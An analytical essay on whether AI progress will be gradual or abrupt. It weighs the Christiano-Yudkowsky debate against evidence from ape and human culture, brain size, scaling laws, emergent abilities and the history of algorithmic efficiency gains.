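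Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%, which seems to count against Christiano's view. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the arguments speculative and thought they covered few of the relevant factors.

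Parrots can form words, but no non-human animal has even a primitive language. Ngo gave a 45% chance that the main reason for such gaps is that natural selection does not directly favour cultural skills in species with weaker minds. This explanation is closest to Christiano's view. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the listener needs some protection against lies. Ngo doubted that such obstacles were decisive, since many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar ones. But he found it plausible that a few thousand years of selective breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

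He gave a 40% chance that culture is not very useful to a species until its general and social skills are good enough. Work by Lewis and Laland suggests that culture becomes much more valuable as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. A modest gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long a skill survives. This increase is steep but continuous, and some skills are much easier to copy than others.

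The remaining 15% was assigned to the possibility that advanced cultural skills are too complex for simpler minds to acquire. If culture was useless or unattainable for apes until they had other abilities, Christiano's explanation fails. Developers could then try to make AI useful from the start and still see a sudden gain once the last prerequisite was in place.

Ngo also doubted that developers would do much better than natural selection. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, and other sciences have overlooked comparably large ideas. He suspected that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. An overlooked idea could also have a larger effect if researchers discover it later, when they have much more computing power.

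Christiano could answer that overlooked ideas rarely cause jumps in other technologies. Ngo thought AI was different because people design neural networks only in outline and leave the details to training. Developers might not understand their systems well enough to notice what is missing. They might also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and so train AI on whatever they can easily measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks, as happened with GPT-3.

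Rohin Shah replied that Ngo should have asked what people optimise for rather than how good they are at optimising. Someone who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra may learn it unusually fast. A graph of their skill would show a jump for algebra but not for physics, because physics was what they had been trying to learn. Similarly, a little culture did not help an individual ape have more offspring, but it would make an AI more useful. Shah would expect gradual progress even from developers as dumb as natural selection, as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness.

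Ngo answered that culture eventually helped humans reproduce a great deal, so one can equally say that natural selection selected for the right thing, but badly. He proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more continuously than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar leap.

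Shah is right that the target matters, and companies have strong reasons to keep aiming for usefulness. Ngo's best point is that they cannot train directly on usefulness in general. Christiano had already acknowledged that one training run can suddenly change abilities it was not optimising, but he did not think this happened to the field as a whole. Unlike natural selection, researchers can notice that a system lacks something useful, as chimpanzees lack language, and deliberately change the next one.

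### Individual intelligence and culture

AI Impacts also objected that humans may owe their success to groups rather than to vastly superior individual minds. Language lets people share innovations, so each person can use discoveries that nobody could make alone. AI Impacts said it would take the hominid argument more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes on measures of cognitive ability that natural selection might plausibly have favoured.

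*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared apes with children too young for schooling or literacy to affect the results. It tested whether humans have more general intelligence, which should put children ahead on every task, or special skills for learning from others. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. Physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach an object. Social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and understanding gestures.

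| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Average age in years | 2.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct on physical tasks | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | About 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall. Chimpanzees did better at adding quantities, using the stick and keeping track of a reward when its location changed. Children did better at some tests of cause and effect, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. Children beat both kinds of ape on five of the six social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that early skills for learning from others give children access to all of their culture's knowledge, and that this access produces most of the other abilities that set human adults apart. They expected a child who grew up outside any culture to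 develop few distinctively human skills.

This is good evidence against a large, general human advantage at the age of two and a half. It is less conclusive about adults, because human brains keep developing for many years and some inborn advantages might appear only later. The social comparison was also somewhat uneven. The children had been using language for about a year, and a human ran every test, so the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species.

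Chimpanzees have traditions. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, they have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. Researchers disagree about whether they also have *cumulative culture*, in which later generations build on what earlier ones achieved. One condition for it is that animals can learn from others what they could not easily work out alone. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reported that chimpanzees can do this. After the researchers taught some chimpanzees a skill, others that had failed to discover it themselves picked it up through social learning.

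The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued, from over 30 years of studies in the wild, that several chimpanzee technologies have a cumulative history. His examples include techniques for extracting honey and catching termites, which differ from place to place and seem to build on a shared repertoire. However, *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that nobody documented that history as it happened. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that chimpanzee technology has accumulated beyond tools with three parts. Early humans and their relatives, by contrast, went from the first stone tools to varied kits of complex ones.

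Human culture therefore looks like a far more effective version of something apes have, rather than a wholly new faculty. This helps gradualists less than one might expect, because apes have achieved so little with their version.

A simple model shows how a modest difference in learning could have produced such different results. Suppose each generation invents new skills equal to 5% of those it has, and loses some through poor copying. If it loses 6%, the stock of skills slowly shrinks. If it loses 4%, the stock grows by 1% a generation, and after 1,000 generations it is about 21,000 times as large. But the first doubling takes about 70 generations, or 1,400 years if a generation lasts 20 years.

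### Whether AI training has an equivalent of culture

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope used culture to argue that the human case is not evidence about AI. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad acceleration in an AI's abilities. Pope agreed that humans went through something like it, but he attributed it to a peculiar inefficiency in how animals learn.

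Nearly everything an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies. Only genes pass reliably to the next generation, and they change very little each time. Pope conservatively assumed that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Once humans could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information around 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

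On this account, individual brains improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient, but the improvement had little effect until culture removed the bottleneck. Humans then began to use a vast amount of learning that had previously been wasted.

Pope saw no comparable waste in AI development. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, rather than training billions of systems, discarding what each has learned and making one slight adjustment to the next. They usually train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than its predecessors that reusing their training would add little. For example, if every model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest one. Pope also pointed out that OpenAI had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained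 with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

He thought a fast takeoff was still possible if AI began to do most AI research, or if AI systems gathered new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists can. But he expected both developments to be less abrupt than the change from genetic to cultural evolution, and he thought forecasters should study them directly instead of drawing analogies to apes.

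The same facts about culture can support the opposite conclusion. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* compared culture to a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that a new method can use all at once. A Stone Age baby raised in a good home today might well grow up to be a fairly ordinary adult, because modern culture would supply what its parents lacked. The internet now holds an enormous amount of knowledge, and an AI that became just good enough to tell good ideas from bad ones might absorb it very quickly.

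The contributor imagined copies of a person spending 1,000 years reading the internet. Copies of a 12-year-old would probably produce nothing valuable, but copies of a 19-year-old might produce extremely useful research. This might be because people fairly suddenly become able to plan their own learning and recognise when it is going wrong.

This reply shows that a cultural explanation of the human case does not rule out a jump in AI. But language models don't gain access to human knowledge suddenly. They learn from human writing from the start of their training, so developers can already see how much each model gets out of it. An overhang would have to come from a much better way of using that knowledge, and Pope's argument gives no reason to think such a method is impossible.

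### What the dispute now depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in 2025 in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page that accompanies their book. They return to Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small, continuous change has a large effect once it crosses a threshold. Human brains have no special engineering module, and they differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in being larger, with some differences in wiring. Our ancestors' brains improved in small steps, yet a giant gap between humans and chimpanzees opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI will probably cross such a threshold too.

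They are less certain what the threshold is. It might have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of several abilities or something nobody has considered. They also admit that language and science may not have the same effect on AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. This concession removes much of the direct analogy and makes their view closer to Pope's than their conclusion suggests.

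They add that their central claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a threshold. A threshold would mainly mean less warning.

The dispute is now mainly about the fourth statement in the argument, the step from apes to AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree that a small change to an ape's mind had enormous consequences, but they disagree about whether AI could become advanced in most respects while lacking something that would make it far more powerful. Apes could remain in that position for millions of years because natural selection had no mechanism for detecting what they lacked.

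*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that long-term memory and continuous learning may be what AI lacks, and that something might "click" once developers add them. Developers already know about these weaknesses, so Christiano's reasoning implies that they will build partial remedies first and that each will make AI somewhat more useful. That would not happen if nobody had recognised the missing ability, or if it brought almost no benefit until it was nearly complete.

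## Brain size and the returns to more computing power

AI Impacts' *brain scaling* argument starts from a guess that the main relevant difference between humans and other apes is brain size. If so, a fairly small increase in size brought an enormous gain in ability, and running an AI on somewhat more hardware might do the same. The second part of the argument is that people with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and that differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some achievements, such as developing new theories in physics. Hardware can vary in size far more than human brains do, so its effect on such skills might be even larger.

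AI Impacts judged this argument weak, partly because natural selection was not aiming at the things humans now excel at. But the group named three questions whose answers could make it compelling:

- Are individual humans radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and could natural selection have favoured those abilities, even indirectly?
- How much of humans' success comes from better individual minds, and how much from things like a new ability to share innovations?
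- How closely does human brain size track intelligence or other important skills?

### Brain size in apes and people

The human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, but the difference in neurons is smaller, at least in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Humans have about 16 billion neurons there (*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 86 billion for the whole brain), while *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for chimpanzees. Elephants have larger brains than humans but only 5.6 billion cortical neurons, so brain volume alone doesn't reliably predict the number of neurons in the cortex.

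Anatomists have found few other large differences. The human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports no difference in the proportions of cell types within them. One exception is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning. It makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (the largest part of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees.

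The argument's first premise is therefore roughly right, but neuron counts also vary widely among people. In each of three studies of the human cortex, the highest count was at least about twice the lowest. That difference is as large as the gap between the average human and the average chimpanzee, although some of it may be measurement error. Doubling the number of neurons does not always produce a gap in ability like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

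The relationship between brain size and test scores is also weak. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier estimates were higher, including 0.51 in the first study to use brain scans and 0.33 in a 2005 meta-analysis. Pietschnig and colleagues also tried many ways of selecting and analysing the data, which gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

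Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in IQ scores that goes with variation in brain size, which is about 6%. For someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, the best guess is an IQ score 3.6 points above average. Individual scores would still be spread around that guess with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 15 for the whole population. Even this weak relationship may be partly indirect, since good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both brain size and test scores.

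The human data explain little of the gap in intelligence between apes and humans, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one standard deviation in human brain size is a tenth of the average. A brain a third of the average size would then be 6.7 standard deviations below average, which at 3.6 IQ points each comes to 24 points. Many pairs of people differ by more than that. Either size matters much more outside the human range, or other changes account for most of the gap.

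### Individual minds and shared knowledge

Evidence is mixed on whether individual humans are radically better than apes. Herrmann and colleagues found that young children matched chimpanzees on physical tasks and were far ahead only on social ones. Memory may be a more promising place to look for a general advantage. Lind, Vinken and colleagues suggest in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023) that differences in how animals recognise and remember information could limit everything they do with it afterwards.

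*The prefrontal cortex* reports that working memory, which holds information for immediate use, is much more developed in humans than in monkeys, although both have the same basic functions. Better working memory would help with language and toolmaking, so natural selection could well have favoured it. If humans have a similarly large advantage over apes, that would strengthen the brain scaling argument.

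Archaeology suggests that better minds alone did not produce most human achievements. The first hunter-gatherers to reach Central Europe, more than 40,000 years ago, carved sequences of signs. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that these sequences required roughly as much capacity for handling information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing that appeared more than 30,000 years later. If people had the necessary ability all that time, something else must have delayed writing, such as the slow accumulation of knowledge or the lack of cities that needed written records.

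### Why developers would already be using the hardware

AI Impacts had another reply, which would apply even if brain size explained everything about humans:

1. Suppose that using more hardware brings outsized gains in AI.
2. Developers will want those gains, so they will keep adding hardware as long as it is worth the cost.
3. By the time AI reaches any particular level, they will therefore already be using extremely large amounts.
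4. After that, they can add more only as their budgets grow or computing gets cheaper, and AI will improve at a similar pace.

More hardware would cause a jump only if the opportunity to use it appeared suddenly. A new algorithm might create such an opportunity by making much better use of existing machines, but then the algorithm would be the source of the jump. Apart from that case, AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect a sudden opportunity.

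This reply assumes that developers notice the gains and can raise the money to pursue them. That has not always been true. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. OpenAI could hardly have made its model more than 100 times larger in a year if it had already been using all the hardware it could afford.

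There is probably less slack now, because developers know that larger models work better, and they spend heavily on them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of research on this kind of training has grown exponentially, and that experiments cost more than the final training runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that AI might cross a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans with a model only "another three or four times larger". They point out that AI models can grow that much quickly. By an unofficial estimate, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier.

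But a thousandfold increase is about five successive fourfold increases, and these made the models far more useful without opening a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. The next increase could still open such a gap, but this record makes it less likely that any particular one will.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can measure the returns to computing power in AI directly. A language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word, and its *loss* is higher when it gives the correct one a low probability. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, following a *power law*:

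loss = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *k* is a constant. If *C* increases tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. Tripling the computing power, an increase comparable to that in size from an ape's brain to a human's, lowers the loss by only 5%.

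On this measure, the returns to more hardware diminish steadily and can be predicted far in advance. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed studies that fitted this simple formula and found exponents close to 0.05 in nearly all of them. OpenAI also used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, a prediction that Pope cited. The pattern extends beyond language. *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the loss of particle physics models to within 1% of the actual value, at up to 113 times the computing power of any model used to make the predictions.

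The simple formula leaves out the unavoidable loss that remains because nobody can predict every next word. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), ignoring this can make the exponent look less than half its true size. If the avoidable loss falls with an exponent of 0.1, ten times the computing power removes 21% of it, which is a better return, though the loss still falls smoothly.

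Experiments that try too few training settings can hide smooth improvement with scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, varying settings such as how quickly the model learns. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so a large model can appear to jump ahead because researchers have not tuned the smaller ones well enough.

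### Abilities that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) documents sudden new abilities like those Branwen saw in GPT-3. It calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

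Such abilities can surprise experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded without the major redesign they had proposed.

But these graphs often have wide gaps in computing power between models. A score that rises between one model and another with 30 times the computing power may have risen gradually in between. Human brains are also far less than 30 times the size of ape brains.

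Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only if the answer matched the correct text exactly or only if the model's top choice was right. When they instead counted the wrong characters in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they asked more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

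The arithmetic is the same for any task that requires a series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p*^*n*. For 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 12% to about 82%:

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
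|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | About 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | About 693 steps |

This gain is real despite the scoring objection, because someone who needs all 20 steps done correctly may have no use for 19. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

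One experiment gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones stayed accurate for more steps. When models answered without reasoning first, even the best one tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so the errors were not independent. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 could complete over 2,100 steps.

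### Sudden changes that remain

The way tests are scored does not explain every abrupt gain in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that MMLU scores began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level. The pattern held when it measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually.

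Chance also affects which models gain an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times from different random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Some models learned a method that worked on the longer numbers while others of the same size failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, so a graph with one model at each size could show a jump even where the odds of success had changed only a little. But there was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful models suddenly appeared.

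Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a mechanism for some of these changes. They studied ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. This happened when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before, it gained most of the ability.

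This evidence supports a limited version of the brain scaling argument. A little more size or training can give a model a skill it completely lacked, but the skills in these experiments were narrow. If thousands of such skills appear at different times, overall ability will still improve fairly smoothly. A jump in general ability would require many of them to appear at about the same time, perhaps because they all depend on one skill the model had lacked.

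### Predicting performance from scale

Sudden abilities would be less worrying if developers could predict them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores rose suddenly, fell, fluctuated or showed no clear trend. Changing the test setup could also change the pattern.

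Researchers at Apple got better results by training their own models under consistent conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to smaller models' scores on 12 popular tests. They used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on a test of mathematical word problems.

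However, they fitted the formula only to scores at least 5 points above chance, so it predicts how an ability will improve once a model has some of it, and is less informative about when the ability will first appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses this harder problem in small training runs. In a final test on ten new runs, the ability appeared within the predicted period every time. But the forecasters already knew which ability to look for, and developers of a new model may not.

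Krajewski and colleagues' formula also helps show when more hardware could cause a jump. In their formula, the negative logarithm of a model's accuracy falls as a power law in computing power. Suppose the reliability of each step in the 20-step task follows this rule, with an illustrative exponent of 0.5. Raising that reliability from 90% to 99% would then take about 110 times as much computing power. If a developer made that increase in a single new model, success on the whole task would go from 12% to 82%. If each new model instead used three times as much computing power as the last, success would rise from 12% to 30%, 50%, 67% and 79% before passing 82%.

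## Whether one key algorithm is missing

Extra hardware could cause a jump if a new algorithm suddenly made much better use of it. AI Impacts' *one algorithm* argument is that intelligence itself might depend on such an algorithm:

1. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one.
2. If it is also valuable, each of those steps is a large advance.
3. Intelligence, or something close enough to it, is both simple and valuable.
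4. AI may therefore reach human level through one or a few large advances.

AI Impacts gave three reasons why people might think intelligence is simple. Natural selection found it fairly quickly. Some people can imagine that a large class of intellectual work requires little more than the mental moves needed for Go and the ability to navigate many different subjects. And deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may already be the key algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

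If deep learning is the key algorithm, AI should improve gradually as budgets grow and computing gets cheaper. A jump is more likely if nobody has found the key algorithm yet, because AI could improve suddenly when someone does.

AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than others, they can't cause them very often. The strength of this reply depends on how rare it is for an advance to be as simple as the missing algorithm would be. In the group's later data, about 1.4% of advances were large, robust jumps. If one advance in ten were that simple, at most 14% of the simple advances could have been jumps. If only one in a hundred were that simple, every one of them could have been a jump.

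AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is particularly simple, even for an innovation, and if very simple innovations regularly caused jumps. The second condition would mean that the group had failed to explore past cases properly.

Few of the ten large jumps it reported in 2020 seem to have come from simple ideas. Most were bigger or longer versions of familiar things, such as the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. The atomic bomb and the 1987 superconductor owed more to scientific discoveries, but building the bomb was complicated.

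### Secret sauce

Christiano called this kind of missing insight *secret sauce*. He thought such insights had rarely transformed a technology in the past, and he saw no reason to expect AI to depend on them more than other technologies do. Earlier applications of AI seemed to him the closest comparison, and key insights had played a relatively small part in those. He asked fast-takeoff proponents for their best historical examples of such insights.

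Yudkowsky answered in 2021 with the examples of humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' work on stability, and several AI systems. One of these systems was AlphaFold 2, the AI company DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It astonished specialists even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. Yudkowsky supposed that precedents for its parts were scattered around the field, and that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. If so, AlphaFold 2 shows how one organisation can get far ahead of rivals that have most of the same ideas, which makes it a poor example of a single missing insight.

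He also described how a last missing piece could matter. In his example, a project builds an AI with perception, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, all of which chimpanzees have. It then adds reflection and gets something like a human mind. Natural selection could not suddenly make human brains 100 times larger, but the project could do the equivalent by using 100 times as many chips.

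On LessWrong, a member of the AISafety.com Reading Group offered the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers) as an example of secret sauce. In the example, four insights together cut a calculation from a decade to a second. A critic replied that one famous insight, Strassen's algorithm, was slower than the textbook method for every matrix that people could multiply in the 1970s. The algorithm uses seven multiplications where the textbook method uses eight, and it repeats this saving on smaller and smaller blocks. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, it needs just over a quarter as many multiplications, but extra additions and other overhead reduce the gain. Strassen's algorithm therefore brought no sudden benefit, even though the idea is simple and its advantage grows with scale.

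### Universality and understanding

A related idea is that AI might cross a *universality threshold*, beyond which a system could keep learning on its own and eventually reach any level of ability. On this view, a weak AI is like a person with a handicap that slowly shrinks, and takeoff would begin once the handicap disappeared.

Christiano expected that if universality was so helpful, developers would reach it early, even if their systems were slower or more expensive as a result. He thought they could have built a universal AI by 2018, but that it would have been too slow to be worth the trouble. The reading group doubted that most AI researchers would agree. It pointed out that developers can't trade speed for universality unless they know how to produce it. If that knowledge is missing, Christiano's answer assumes that the secret sauce has already been found.

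Yudkowsky did not see why the claim about 2018 implied a slow takeoff. He thought the first dangerous AI might be the first to improve properly with more computing power, the first to find the real core of generality, or the first whose improvements set off a chain reaction. Christiano called all three models "bonkers" and wanted to bet against them, but the two struggled to find a bet because Yudkowsky's models implied few distinctive predictions about the years before such a system.

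Christiano also discussed the argument that an AI might go from understanding very little to understanding almost everything because all knowledge is connected. He wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. Yudkowsky said that it was not his argument. His was about how widely the abilities behind early toolmaking turned out to apply.

He described the neural networks of 2021 as memorising many shallow patterns, which worked well where data were plentiful but did not generalise far beyond those data. He allowed that some intermediate kind of generality might exist, but said nobody had seen it. He also suggested that many abilities had seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

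One LessWrong contributor argued that this kind of sudden change would not require a missing algorithm. Ordinary training might produce a model just good enough to improve its own ways of thinking, and the gains would then compound. Evidence that no key algorithm is missing therefore doesn't count against every kind of threshold in learning.

### If AlphaZero was a jump

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AI Impacts had heard that AlphaZero was a jump in progress, at least in one system's ability to play several games. If it was, similar technology might be unusually likely to produce more jumps.

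The group had not checked this claim. It asked whether anyone had made much effort to build a single system for several games, since neglected measures can jump easily. It also thought that one jump among many areas of AI would be little help in predicting where the next would occur. Suppose researchers had followed 50 measures of AI progress for ten years and found one large jump. That would be one jump per 500 years of data, about twice the rate in the group's historical trends, but a given measure would still have only a 0.2% chance of jumping in a given year.

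AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Such a jump would raise the base rate for AI and suggest that people who expect jumps are right, even if nobody has made a good argument for their view. The group thought it might change its view by more than the base rate alone would justify. That extra change makes sense if people expected jumps before AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero appeared, but much less if they expect jumps because of those programs.

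Yudkowsky was in the first group, and he thought the years from 2015 to 2020 had favoured his side of the debate with Hanson even more than he had expected. He noted that AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the size of the break, and that Go had received too little investment before DeepMind to show how a heavily funded field would progress.

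As an example, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that did not work at all until someone told its developers about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano expected this to happen constantly to individual projects, but not to the best systems in the world, because their developers would already have made the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky's best answer was that heavy spending on AI might include little spending on the approach that matters. The decisive system might come from a neglected area of the field, where someone could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Christiano predicted that the decisive system would be a straightforward example of technology that was already earning trillions.

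Some investors now back researchers who think new ideas are needed. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet, expects an "age of research" to follow the age of scaling, which lasted from 2020 to 2025. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. Such funding makes it less likely that a promising alternative will go unfunded, though it may also make a breakthrough more likely.

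### Where progress in language models has come from

Researchers can check how much past progress depended on a few insights. They usually measure an improvement by how much computing power it saves, so a method that needs a tenth as much to reach the same performance is a tenfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from historical data that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

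In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations to find out where such gains came from. Most innovations saved less than half the computing power, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network, but the innovations together achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement.

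The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, its 2017 successor, can consult many earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power, from about eightfold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one.

They extended these curves to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. *Chinchilla scaling*, which gives a model more training data for its size, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

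This is the best evidence for the one-algorithm argument, since a single idea produced most of the measured gain. But the LSTM curve comes from small experiments, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates it to about 100,000 times as much computing power. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues had earlier searched their historical data for innovations that change how performance scales, and found the effect negligible.

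Even if the estimate is right, the jump was modest by AI Impacts' measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of each gain by the logarithm of 4.1 shows how many years of that growth would have had the same effect:

| Advance | Gain in efficiency | Years of growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|
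| Transformer, at 2017 scale | About 77 times | 3.1 |
| Transformer, at 2023 scale | 352 times | 4.2 |
| Chinchilla scaling, at 2023 scale | 3.7 times | 0.9 |
| Early reasoning training | About 10 times | 1.6 |

On this trend, a ten-year jump would require an algorithm about 1.3 million times more efficient. Including ordinary algorithmic progress in the trend would make the jumps in the table even smaller. However, a new method's advantage can't be measured as a saving in computing power if it does something the old method could never do at any scale.

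The estimate for reasoning training comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more computing power OpenAI would have needed to train GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to match its early reasoning model o1 on science and mathematics tests. They attributed about half of the benefit to the training itself, which improves answers even when the model does not reason first. As Gundlach and colleagues note, reasoning models are also much more expensive to run.

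A tenfold gain is large but not unique. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. This pattern looks more like ordinary research than a search for one key algorithm.

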